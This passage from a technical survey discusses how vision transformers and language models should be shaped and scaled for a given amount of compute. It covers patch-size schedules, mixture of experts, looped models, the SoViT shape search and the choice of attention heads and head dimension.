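If large patches take less compute and small patches reach higher accuracy, a training run can start with large patches and finish with small ones. Beyer and colleagues tried several such schedules, which generally gave higher accuracy than a fixed patch size for the same compute.

To decide when to switch patch size, Anagnostidis and colleagues fitted a separate curve of error against compute for each size, using the same form as Zhai and colleagues. Large patches give the lowest error when compute is scarce, and smaller ones overtake them as it grows. At any given error, the schedule uses the patch size whose curve predicts the least additional compute for the next small reduction. In practice, it starts with the largest patches and moves down step by step.

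The schedules reduced the patch size from 60 pixels to 8 on 120-pixel images, which raised the number of tokens from 4 to 225. They cut the compute needed to reach a given error by up to 60% for a model with 12 blocks of width 640, and by half for a ViT-Base compared with the best fixed patch size. Schedules that switched at evenly spaced points did less well, so the timing contributed to the gain. Increasing the model's width during training also saved compute, and changing both width and patch size saved more.

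The crossing curves also mean that the best patch size depends on the budget, as the best N does. In *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers*, Gupta, Dandurand and colleagues (2026) later varied the patch size within a single image, training a model to use small patches only where the detail matters for the task. It matched the classification accuracy of full-resolution models with 30% fewer tokens.

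### Models that separate parameters from compute

Language models can break the link between N and compute as well, through their architecture. A mixture of experts adds parameters with little extra compute, the reverse of shrinking the patches. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including ordinary ones for comparison, with up to 200 billion parameters. They found that they needed two quantities to predict the loss L: the compute per forward pass, F, and the total number of parameters, P. With B = P/F, their law is

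log L = a log F + b log B + c log F log B + d,

with an adjustment that makes the effect of B level off at both extremes. Both a and b are negative, so more compute and more parameters each lower the loss. The constant c is positive, so extra experts help less as the model grows. According to the fit, a routed model that uses 5 million parameters per token can perform as well as an ordinary model with 55 million.

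*Looped* models are closer to the case of small patches, because L loops take about L times the compute with the same number of parameters (*How to Loop Your Transformer*, 2026). The recurrent transformers that Kaplan and colleagues tested were an early example. Looping lets a model do more with its weights but does not let it store more in them, as *Truncate or Not?* (2026) describes.

Looping helps most when data is scarce. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests language models trained repeatedly on the same text. Adding loops took 2.2 times less compute than enlarging the model to reach the same loss, because the loops added no parameters that could overfit. The advantage of small patches on ImageNet may have a similar cause, although small patches, unlike loops, also supply new detail.

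Scaling laws in N and the number of training tokens D cannot fairly compare models that use very different amounts of compute at the same N. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) makes this point about looped models. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) accounts for the difference by counting a block's parameters once per pass when calculating compute.

### FLOPs per token as a measure of size

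A more general solution is to measure a model's size by its compute per token, M, instead of N. Training compute is then

C = MD,

which replaces the approximation C = 6ND. M includes the pairwise attention term, which the older formula normally drops, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted M for its first large language model in 2024. The fitted exponents, as listed in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its writers have since updated, were 0.524 for the best model size and 0.476 for the amount of data.

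Using M, the compute per token, fixes premise 4 for text but only partly for images. In ViT-B, halving the patch side from 16 pixels to 8 raises M by 12%, from about 0.53 to 0.60 GFLOPs per token in training. The rest of the 4.5-fold rise in compute comes from D, the number of tokens, because each image now has four times as many. The formula gives the right total but counts most of the increase as more data, even though the model sees the same images. A scaling law for images therefore has to treat the number of images and the number of tokens per image separately.

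*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses M to compare two kinds of model that take in both images and text. One passes each image through a pretrained vision transformer with about 400 million parameters before the language model receives it. The other, called *encoder-free*, feeds the patches almost directly into the language model. Both give the language model one token for every 32 × 32 pixels, so token count does not affect the comparison.

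For predicting text about images, the best M grew as C^0.464 with the encoder and as C^0.570 without it. With ten times the compute, the best language model is 2.9 times as large with the encoder and 3.7 times as large without it. The encoder-free language model probably has to grow faster because it must learn to process images as well as text. For text alone, the exponents were almost equal, at 0.422 and 0.427. The encoder-free models needed more compute to reach the same loss on images throughout the tested range, up to 10²¹ FLOPs, but the fitted curves meet when extrapolated to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

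These exponents depend on what M includes, much as the exponents for language models depended on whether embeddings were counted. Chen and colleagues first counted only the language model's compute. When they added the encoder's compute, the exponent for models with an encoder fell from 0.464 to 0.273, because a fixed-size encoder takes up a smaller share of the compute as the model grows. The encoder-free exponent stayed at 0.570. Neither exponent shows how patch size should change with compute, since the number of tokens per image was fixed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also held patch size fixed when they searched for the best shape of a vision transformer.

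## Finding the best shape for a given amount of compute

Growing depth, width and MLP width equally is the right policy only if their returns diminish at suitably matched rates, and nobody had measured those rates for vision transformers until 2023. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured them by searching for the shape that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute. They called the resulting models SoViT, for "shape-optimized vision transformer". They knew of two earlier proposals for transformers, one favouring depth and the other width, but neither had shown a clear gain for images at equal compute.

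### One dimension at a fixed budget

Suppose a designer varies a single dimension x, such as depth, and makes the others large enough not to hold the model back. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume that the error then depends on x and on training compute t as

f(x, t) = αx^(−a) + (βx^b + ξ)t^(−c) + ε,

where all the constants are positive. The first term is the error that comes from too small a model, and it shrinks as x grows. The second comes from too little training. It shrinks with compute but grows with x, because a larger model needs more arithmetic per image and so sees fewer images for the same budget. The last constant, ε, is the floor.

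With t fixed, one part of the error falls as x grows and another part rises, so the best x lies where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

aαx^(−a−1) = bβx^(b−1)t^(−c).

Multiplying both sides by x^(a+1) and rearranging gives x^(a+b) = (aα/bβ)t^c, so the best value is

x* = (aα/bβ)^(1/(a+b)) · t^s, with s = c/(a + b).

Only one positive x, x*, satisfies this. The error falls until x reaches x* and rises afterwards, so x* is the only minimum. The factor in front of t^s does not depend on compute, so s alone determines how fast the dimension should grow.

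The exponent b reflects how steeply compute per image rises with a dimension. If the training part of the error depended only on the number of images, to the power −c, then b would equal c for depth, because doubling the blocks halves the number of images at fixed compute. For width, b would lie between c and 2c, because the attention matrices grow with the square of the width and the MLP matrices grow in proportion to it. A larger b makes s smaller, so width should grow more slowly than depth unless its other exponent, a, offsets this.

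### A star, a grid and a joint step

To estimate s for each dimension, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran a *star sweep*. The centre of the star is a large model with width 1,968, depth 40 and MLP width 6,144. They varied one dimension at a time, trying six smaller values while keeping the other two at the centre's values. Depth ranged from 8 to 24, width from 608 to 1,648, and MLP width from 1,088 to 3,072. They trained each model on Google's JFT-3B for 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps with 128 images per step, or 64 to 256 million images in total, and measured ten-shot error on ImageNet.

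The star sweep gives the growth rates but no starting point. To find one, the researchers ran a *grid sweep* of small models, training all 64 combinations of four widths, four depths and four MLP widths on 600 million images each. The model they picked has width 608, depth 10 and MLP width 928. They made sure that it lay inside the grid, because if it had been on the edge, there might have been a better model outside.

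The reported total is 115 experiments, whereas the Chinchilla study needed more than 400 to optimise the parameter count alone. The method needs fewer because its formula describes models that are too large or too small for their budget as well as the best ones, so every run contributes to the fit.

The last step enlarges all three dimensions together. If compute rises by a factor of τ, the recipe treats the rise as three successive increases of τ^(1/3), one for each dimension, so a dimension with exponent s grows by a factor of τ^(s/3). Some such split is necessary because each s applies only when one dimension changes alone. Applying all three exponents in full to the small starting model would give it about 12 times as many parameters for ten times the compute, and it would have to train on fewer images than before.

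Two checks support the fitted formula. It predicted the error of the central model, which was not used in the fit, and c was about 0.65 whichever dimension varied. The values of s also hardly changed when the test used 5 or 25 labelled images per class instead of 10, although a and b did change.

### What ten times the compute buys

The table gives the exponents, the growth they imply for tenfold compute, and the same growth expressed as a power of the non-embedding parameter count N:

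| Dimension | s | Growth for tenfold compute | Power of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.22 | ×1.18 | 0.18 |
| Depth | 0.45 | ×1.41 | 0.38 |
| MLP width | 0.60 | ×1.58 | 0.50 |

The attention weights, 4ℓd², grow by a factor of 1.41 × 1.18², or about 2.0. The MLP weights, 2ℓdm, grow by 1.41 × 1.18 × 1.58, or about 2.65. The whole model grows by a factor between these two, close to the 2.5 that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report, though the version they first submitted gave 7. N therefore grows as C^0.40. Depth grows as C^0.15, which is N^(0.15/0.40), or about N^0.38.

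If all three dimensions grew equally, each would have a power of one third. Depth grows only slightly faster than that. The recipe departs more from equal growth in the two widths, widening the MLP much faster than the tokens. In the small starting model, the MLP is only 1.5 times as wide as the tokens, instead of the usual four times.

The exponents for a second set of tasks were almost the same. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attached a two-layer text decoder to the image encoder and measured its loss on captioning, reading text in images and answering two sets of questions about images. They got exponents of 0.25 for width, 0.49 for depth and 0.62 for MLP width. However, the best shape for a small model, which is the starting point for scaling, was different for these tasks than for classification.

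The power of 0.38 is less firmly established than the exponents behind it, because it assumes that each increase in compute is split equally among the three dimensions. If half went to depth and a quarter to each of the other two, depth would grow as nearly N^0.6 based on the same measurements. The team calls the equal split the simplest choice and accepts that a better one may exist.

The two SoViT models with published shapes also don't follow the rounded rule exactly. SoViT-150m has a width of 880, a depth of 18 and an MLP width of 2,320. SoViT-400m was trained with nearly fifty times as much compute. For that increase, the rule predicts a width of about 1,170, a depth of 32 and an MLP width of about 5,000, but the actual values are 1,152, 27 and 4,304.

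### Shape at equal size and equal compute

SoViT-150m is the most direct test in vision of premise 2, that shape matters little once N is fixed. It has the same compute budget as a ViT-B/14 trained on 4 billion images. In the ten-shot ImageNet test, ViT-B/14 reached 76.6% and SoViT-150m reached 78.5%.

These two models also differ in size. The formula for block weights gives about 129 million for SoViT-150m and 85 million for ViT-B. At equal compute, the larger model therefore trained on fewer images, about 2.6 billion. To separate size from shape, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a third model, B-150m, with ViT-B's shape and SoViT-150m's size. It reached 77.9%, so the better size added 1.3 points and the better shape another 0.6.

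If "the same shape" means the same proportions, B-150m has about 14 blocks of width 880, with MLPs four times as wide as the tokens. SoViT-150m has 18 blocks of the same width, with MLPs 2.6 times as wide as the tokens. In that case, the 0.6 points came from moving weights out of the MLPs and into four more blocks.

They also moved SoViT-150m's dimensions away from the predicted optimum one at a time, adjusting the length of training to keep compute fixed. The table gives their ten-shot accuracies in percent:

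| Dimension changed | 33% smaller | Predicted optimum | 33% larger | 200% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 76.4 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 76.7 |
| Depth | 76.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| MLP width | 77.1 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

Width is the only dimension with a clear best value in the middle of the range tested. Cutting any dimension by a third lowers performance by 1.4 to 2.1 points, but enlarging the MLP makes little difference, and the deeper models did slightly better than the supposed optimum. Differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points may be noise, but even so, these results don't show that 18 blocks is better than 24.

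Each of these changes also alters N, so they are not pure tests of shape. Sorting the models by N shows how much of the pattern size can explain. The dimensions of the altered models and of B-150m are approximate, and so are their parameter counts:

| Model | Depth | Width | MLP width | N | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 18 | 590 | 2,320 | 74M | 76.4 |
| ViT-B/14 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 85M | 76.6 |
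| Shallower | 12 | 880 | 2,320 | 86M | 76.5 |
| Narrower MLP | 18 | 880 | 1,550 | 105M | 77.1 |
| B-150m | 14 | 880 | 3,520 | 130M | 77.9 |
| SoViT-150m | 18 | 880 | 2,320 | 129M | 78.5 |
| Wider MLP | 18 | 880 | 3,090 | 154M | 78.3 |
| Deeper | 24 | 880 | 2,320 | 172M | 78.8 |
| Wider | 18 | 1,170 | 2,320 | 196M | 78.1 |

Up to about 105 million parameters, accuracy rises with N and shape has little visible effect. ViT-B/14 and the shallower SoViT have nearly the same N, and their accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other despite quite different proportions between width and MLP size. Most of the loss from cutting a dimension therefore seems to come from having too few parameters for the compute budget. Shape has a visible effect from about 130 million parameters upwards, where models of similar size differ by about 0.6 points.

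B-150m has an error of 22.1% and SoViT-150m has 21.5%, a relative difference of about 3%. Kaplan and colleagues found variation of the same order in the loss of language models, although error and loss are different measures. The result fits their claim that performance depends only weakly on shape. A designer might still care about shape, since the 0.6-point difference is nearly half the gain from the better size.

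### SoViT-400m against ViT-g

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set the larger budget to the compute needed to train ViT-g/14 on 16 billion images. For that budget, their recipe gave SoViT-400m/14, which has 428 million parameters compared with ViT-g's 1,011 million. The smaller model needs less than half the compute per image, so the same budget covers 40 billion images. Training therefore made about 13 passes over JFT-3B for SoViT-400m and about 5 for ViT-g.

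SoViT-400m and ViT-g used equal numbers of operations and took roughly equal time to run, at 230,000 and 210,000 TPUv3 core-hours respectively. The team corrected the SoViT-400m figure after submitting the paper. The original figure of 155,000 would have been a large saving.

| Test | ViT-L/16 | SoViT-400m/14 | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, fine-tuned at 518 pixels | – | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier on all labels | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
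| ImageNet, ten-shot | 81.5 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 79.9 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| ObjectNet, linear classifier | 63.5 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Questions about text in images (OCR-VQA) | 48.3 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Questions about scenes (GQA) | 55.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Panoptic segmentation | 43.5 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

In the zero-shot test, a text encoder matches each image to a class name, with no labelled examples. Panoptic segmentation assigns every pixel to an object or a background region.

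SoViT-400m matches ViT-g on classification with less than half the compute. At 518 pixels it takes 1,374 GFLOPs per image, while ViT-g takes 3,208. It does worse on segmentation, where it barely beats ViT-L, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such dense tasks may need another shape. On GQA, too, SoViT-400m is closer to ViT-L than to ViT-g, although they describe the question-answering results as on par. The shape was chosen using a ten-shot ImageNet test, which apparently doesn't predict performance well on some other tasks.

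The experiment doesn't show how much of SoViT-400m's tie with ViT-g is due to shape, because the two models differ in more than their proportions. SoViT-400m is also smaller and trained on 2.5 times as many images, much as Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher and trained on more data. Isolating the effect of shape would require a model with ViT-g's proportions, 428 million parameters and 40 billion training images, and the team reports no such model. The only control of this kind is B-150m, at a much smaller scale, where size accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

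Later models give some indirect evidence. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained encoders of three sizes, L, So400m and g, to match images with their captions. All three saw 40 billion examples, so g received far more compute than So400m. With 256 tokens per image, ten-shot ImageNet accuracy was 78.8% for L, 79.7% for So400m and 82.1% for g. The tie between So400m and g disappears when both train on the same number of images.

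The optimised shape shows no clear advantage either. When accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, a straight line between the L and g models passes through 79.7% at So400m's size, which is what So400m scored. Three models trained on captions are weak evidence about a shape fitted on JFT-3B, but they suggest that SoViT-400m matched ViT-g mainly because it trained for longer, and that its proportions helped less.

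### Limits of the recipe

The search covered three dimensions and fixed the rest. Every model in the star sweep had 16 attention heads, so the head dimension scaled with the width. Every model used 14-pixel patches. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues later used the FlexiViT method to retrain SoViT-400m to accept many patch sizes, and it still outperformed several reference models, but they note that another patch size could still be the best use of compute. The recipe therefore doesn't cover how patch size should change with the compute budget.

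The sweeps also used a single learning rate, 0.0008, for every shape. If that rate suited some shapes better than others, the exponents partly reflect that difference. The formula assumes unlimited data, which is reasonable when training on a few hundred million images from JFT-3B but less so for 13 passes over the dataset. The exponents are based entirely on JFT-3B, which is private.

*InternVL* (2023) reports that depth, head dimension and MLP width had "little impact on the performance" of a larger vision transformer, with 6 billion parameters, when the parameter count was held equal. Using public data, the team tried depths of 32, 48, 64 and 80, head dimensions of 64 and 128, and MLPs 4 or 8 times as wide as the tokens, and adjusted the model's width to keep its size constant. With the usual MLP, 4 times as wide as the tokens, those depths correspond to aspect ratios from about 120 down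 to about 30. Shallower models ran faster only while the GPUs had spare capacity. The team therefore chose the configuration that trained most stably, with 48 blocks of width 3,200.

This result agrees with premise 2 more closely than the SoViT results do, but it is a weaker test because the models were trained on a subset of only 100 million image-caption pairs. That is very little data for 6 billion parameters, and a shortage of data can hide differences between shapes.

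Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of the recipe without refitting its exponents. *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers* (2025) gives some support to the recipe's advice that ViT-B-sized models need narrower MLPs. It reports that narrowing the MLPs of ViT-B/16 slightly raised ImageNet accuracy and made training more stable. However, the narrow MLPs started from slices of wider ones, which may have helped them.

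Its emphasis on depth works less well on small datasets. In *Leaner Transformers* (2025), versions of ViT-B with 8 layers and at least 12 heads had fewer parameters than the 12-layer original and were more accurate on ImageNet. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), wider models that reuse a single block did better than narrow models made of separate blocks, at a small, roughly equal parameter budget. The models were not matched on compute, however, and reusing a wide block takes a lot of it.

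The two ViT-B studies trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, where removing weights can help just by reducing overfitting, so their results are weak evidence about the best shape for billions of images. They do show that whether depth or width is better can depend on the data, as the value of smaller patches did.

### Choosing a shape without training

Even 115 runs take a lot of compute, so some researchers have tried to rank shapes before any training. In *Auto-Scaling Vision Transformers Without Training*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) feed a circle of artificial inputs through a network with random weights and measure how far the network stretches it. They reason that a network that stretches the circle more can represent more complicated functions.

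To check this, they fully trained 87 networks on ImageNet and compared the two rankings. The Kendall correlation was 0.49, so the measure computed on untrained networks puts a random pair in the right order about three times in four. They combined it with a second measure, of how easily the network should train, to guide a search that took seven hours on one GPU. The program then took another five hours to enlarge the winner step by step to about 100 million parameters. At each step it compared 16 ways of adding a block and widening the network, and kept the one that ranked best.

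The procedure tended to produce shallower, wider networks than random growth did. Its models were 0.3 to 0.7 points more accurate than randomly enlarged ones and used fewer operations, but had 9% to 24% more parameters.

The correlation of 0.49 does not show that the measure can be used to choose between a deeper and a wider model, because all 87 networks in the check had the same number of blocks and the same base width. They differed in other features, such as patch overlap and MLP width. Chen and colleagues also worked with networks that reduce the number of tokens in stages, so their preference for width may not apply to a plain vision transformer.

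### The 400m shape in later models

Google used SoViT-400m's shape, under the name So400m, in its SigLIP image encoders, which many developers connect to language models. Tschannen and colleagues kept the architecture for SigLIP 2 so that existing users could swap in the new weights and tokenizer. They used the same shape for the text encoder, although the original search fitted it only to images. The shape has therefore persisted partly because keeping it was convenient, and its popularity is not new evidence that it is the best one.

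So400m encoders remain competitive. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a SigLIP 2 So400m/14 encoder with 384-pixel images ranks third, averaging 54.49 over eleven tests. The SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel images ranks fourth, at 54.47 with the same language model. ViT-L has about 30% fewer parameters and its standard, unoptimised shape, but it processes 1,024 tokens per image instead of 729. By the formulas for forward compute, it needs about 720 GFLOPs per image and So400m needs about 670. The extra tokens made up for the smaller model and older shape at nearly equal compute.

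## Attention heads and head dimension

Every model in the SoViT star sweep had 16 attention heads, so the head dimension grew from 38 in the narrowest model to 123 in the widest. The exponent for width therefore combines the effects of wider tokens and wider heads. Parameter count cannot separate these effects because it does not depend on how a model divides its attention into heads.

### Why N does not change

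In a block of width d with h heads, each head works with vectors of length k = d/h. It has a d × k matrix for queries, another for keys, another for values, and a k × d matrix for its output, which makes 4dk weights. All h heads together have 4dhk = 4d² weights, whatever h is.

Kaplan and colleagues also give a more general formula, N = 2ℓd(2a + m) in the notation used here, where a = hk is the combined dimension of the heads. N therefore depends on the number of heads and their dimension only through their product. ViT-B has about 85 million non-embedding parameters whether it uses 12 heads of dimension 64, 3 of dimension 256 or one of dimension 768, so N cannot predict any difference in performance between these models.

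The set of *attention patterns* does change. Each head produces one pattern, which is the table of weights with which every token averages the values of all the tokens. With twelve heads instead of three, a block has twelve patterns instead of three, each computed from shorter vectors.

### What a narrow head cannot express

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, argue that a head needs vectors at least as long as the input sequence. For n tokens, let Q and K be the n × k matrices of a head's queries and keys. The scores are

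S = QKᵀ/√k,

and the rank of S, the number of linearly independent rows it has, is at most k. Softmax then turns row i into weights P_ij = exp(S_ij)/Z_i, where Z_i makes the row sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

log P_ij = S_ij − log Z_i.

Subtracting one constant from each row raises the rank by at most one, so the matrix of log weights has rank at most k + 1.

With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 256 tokens. A head of dimension 64 can produce only attention patterns whose matrix of log weights has rank 65 or less, while the matrix for an arbitrary pattern can have rank 256. For example, the head cannot produce the pattern in which every patch gives itself a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 255. An arbitrary pattern has 256 × 255 = 65,280 free parameters, and a head of dimension 64 can set at most 28,608.

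The limit applies to exact patterns, and a narrow head can approximate many patterns that it cannot match exactly. In 64 dimensions, 256 random directions are nearly at right angles to one another. If each token's query points the same way as its own key, with a score a little over 8, about 90% of the token's attention weight falls on itself. The only error is that the other 10% is not spread evenly over the remaining tokens, which may not matter much for recognising an image.

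Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that a head dimension equal to the sequence length n is enough when the token vectors are linearly independent. To prove that a smaller dimension can fail, they give only one example, with two tokens of width 1, but the rank argument covers the general case. They recommend setting the head dimension to the sequence length and choosing the number of heads freely. For ViT-B/16, keeping 12 heads and increasing their dimension to 196 would raise N from 85 million to about 143 million. Keeping N fixed at that head dimension would allow fewer than four heads.

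### Why more heads might still be better

A head gives each token a single weighted average. If a patch needs information from both its left neighbour and distant patches of the same texture, one head has to blend the two. Adding a second head allows the model to keep them separate.

Counting free numbers across the whole layer also favours narrow heads. Twelve heads of dimension 64 can set up to 343,296 numbers, while three of dimension 256 can set 195,840. By this count, the extra patterns more than make up for the rank limit on each head, but a layer that can set more numbers does not necessarily perform better.

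Extra patterns are useful only if the heads do different things. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that many small heads are best for a fixed total dimension, provided their errors are uncorrelated. It also finds that the best head dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of training examples. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that spreading the dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations a layer has to represent, until the heads become so small that the rank limit is the main constraint.

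### Redundant heads in trained models

Early evidence on how many heads a transformer needs came from *pruning*, which removes heads from a trained model. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from the encoder of a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and 4 of those 8 improved the translations. When they instead removed heads cumulatively, in order of estimated importance, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance fell noticeably, and further pruning made it drop sharply. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from another translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality.

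Vision transformers have redundant heads too. In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) examined the 144 heads of a DINOv2 ViT-B and found pairs in the same layer with nearly identical patterns. They then pruned the model while retraining it, and report that this saved a lot of compute and preserved the model's core performance.

Pruning results do not show that designers should start with fewer heads. Pruning removes weights, so it does not compare models of equal N, and the surviving heads come from a model that trained with all of them. Michel and colleagues found that all heads in a small translation model were about equally important in the first two passes over the data, and that some became expendable only later. A model may need to start with many heads to end up with a few good ones.

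### Language models of equal size

Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of attention heads directly at fixed N, and the loss changed by no more than a few percent. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT-Large, which has 24 layers of width 1,024 and 336 million parameters. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, it scored 90.89 with 8 heads, 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. These differences are small but larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.15. Most of the pretraining used sequences of 128 tokens, which equals the head dimension with 8 heads, so the result fits the rank argument. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that too few heads hurt performance.

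Another of their experiments suggests that making the head dimension larger than the sequence length does not improve performance. They set the number of heads and the head dimension independently in models of width 512. Two of these models have 218 million parameters, one with 16 heads of dimension 128 and the other with 8 heads of dimension 256. The first scored 90.43 on SQuAD and the second scored 90.33. Both scored 83.9 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

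Much larger differences appear when the text is long. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 262,144. In the layers that attend to the whole text, they compared heads of 128, 256 and 512, reducing the number of heads to keep the parameter count the same. The table gives scores out of 100. The retrieval scores average 13 tasks, most of them about finding information in a long text, at seven lengths:

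| Head dimension | Retrieval, 0.6B | Retrieval, 3B | Short tasks, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 49.7 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 48.6 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 50.5 |

The models were tested on the short tasks after a further round of fine-tuning. Pretraining loss hardly changed with head dimension. In the long-text stage, the 0.6-billion-parameter model with the lowest loss had a head dimension of 256, but a head dimension of 512 was better for retrieval. Premise 5, that pretraining loss stands for the performance one wants, fails here. Kaplan and colleagues could have been right about the loss and still have missed a 15-point difference on a task that matters to users.

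The size of the effect is uncertain because the smaller model's scores had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points across runs, and each 3-billion-parameter version had only one run.

Lengthening only the queries and keys to 512 raised the smaller model's retrieval score to 37.8, while lengthening only the values left it at 31.3. The rank argument predicts this, because the rank limit applies to the attention scores, which don't depend on the values. However, wide heads kept most of their advantage when Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during the long-text stage, so the explanation cannot be simply that wide heads learn better patterns from long texts. Even a head dimension of 512 is far smaller than the sequence length of 262,144 tokens, so the recommendation to match the two is impractical here.

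At very small sizes, the number of heads matters less than depth. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) tests text models with 2 to 6 heads and 2 to 6 layers, all adjusted to the same total size of about a million parameters. Going from two layers to five lowered the loss by 0.06 to 0.11 bits per character, while varying the number of heads usually changed it by a few hundredths.

Differences this small can easily arise by accident. In an early version of the experiment in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026), models with 10 and 32 heads saw the training data in different orders despite starting from the same random seed, because the number of heads affects how many random numbers are used to set up the model. After this was fixed, 10 heads still matched 32 on two tasks.

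### Head dimension in the large vision models

The designers of the largest vision transformers mostly let the heads get wider. The widths and head counts below come from the original vision transformer paper, Zhai and colleagues and *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*:

| Model | Width | Heads | Head dimension | Patches at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 196 |
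| ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 196 |
| ViT-H/14 | 1,280 | 16 | 80 | 256 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,408 | 16 | 88 | 256 |
| ViT-G/14 | 1,664 | 16 | 104 | 256 |
| ViT-e/14 | 1,792 | 16 | 112 | 256 |
| ViT-22B/14 | 6,144 | 48 | 128 | 256 |

From ViT-L to ViT-e, the number of heads stayed at 16 while the width grew by 75%. If heads had grown in proportion to width from ViT-B onwards, ViT-G would have 26 heads and ViT-22B would have 96. Zhai and colleagues varied the number of heads when they simulated speed and memory, but the simulation did not account for accuracy.

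Every head dimension in the table is below the number of patches, so the rank limit applies to all these models. Fine-tuning on larger images makes this limit more restrictive. At 518 pixels, ViT-g receives 1,369 patches, but its head dimension is still 88.

Joint scaling also tightens the limit. Halving the patch side quadruples the number of tokens. If the width doubles at the same time and the number of heads stays fixed, the head dimension doubles, so its ratio to the sequence length halves. If the number of heads doubles too, the head dimension doesn't change, and the ratio falls to a quarter. The low-rank argument is therefore a reason not to add heads while shrinking the patches.

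### Trading depth for heads

*Leaner Transformers*, the 2025 study in which 8-layer versions of ViT-B beat the 12-layer original, argues for more heads. Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey trained versions of ViT-B with 2 to 18 heads on ImageNet. Accuracy rose with the number of heads, both at 12 layers and at 8. They then reduced the depth further and halved the MLP width:

| Model | Layers | Heads | MLP width | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
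|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, original | 12 | 12 | 3,072 | 86.6M | 80.1% |
| ViT-B, leaner | 7 | 16 | 1,536 | 40.1M | 80.4% |
| ViT-L, original | 24 | 16 | 4,096 | 203.6M | 80.6% |
| ViT-L, leaner | 8 | 30 | 2,048 | 98.6M | 81.1% |

The size given for the original ViT-L, 203.6 million parameters, does not match its shape. Its MLP width of 4,096 implies about 303 million parameters, while a width of 2,048 would give 203.6 million, so the saving for that model is uncertain.

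Every head kept a dimension of 64, so the experiment changed the heads' combined dimension along with their number. Each extra head added about 197,000 weights to a block of ViT-B, and 16 heads have a combined dimension of 1,024 in a model of width 768. The gain may come from this larger combined dimension, and 8 heads of dimension 128 might have done just as well.

The study's theory has the same gap. According to the theory, more heads improve the *condition number* of the attention output, a measure of how evenly a matrix stretches its inputs, which affects how easily a network trains. For n tokens and random head outputs of combined length D, the theorem gives a condition number of about (√D + √n)/(√D − √n). This formula contains D but not the number of heads, so splitting a fixed D into more heads would not change the result. Saratchandran and colleagues acknowledge that longer heads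 would have the same effect as more heads, but prefer more heads because they run in parallel.

Making the MLPs up to eight times as wide as the tokens added far more weights than the extra heads did, but changed accuracy much less. At least on ImageNet, a parameter in attention apparently contributed more to accuracy than one in the MLP. N cannot show this difference because it counts both kinds of parameter equally.

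### Should heads grow in step with width?

Adding heads in proportion to width keeps the head dimension constant. The clearest support for this comes from a very small text model. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained transformers with three blocks of width 128 to predict Wikipedia text character by character. They fixed the combined length of the heads at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 and varied the number of heads. The best head dimension was about 16 each time, so the best number of heads rose from roughly 32 to 128. But they enlarged only the attention part and kept the token width fixed. The long-text results of Tokui and colleagues instead support using fewer, wider heads.

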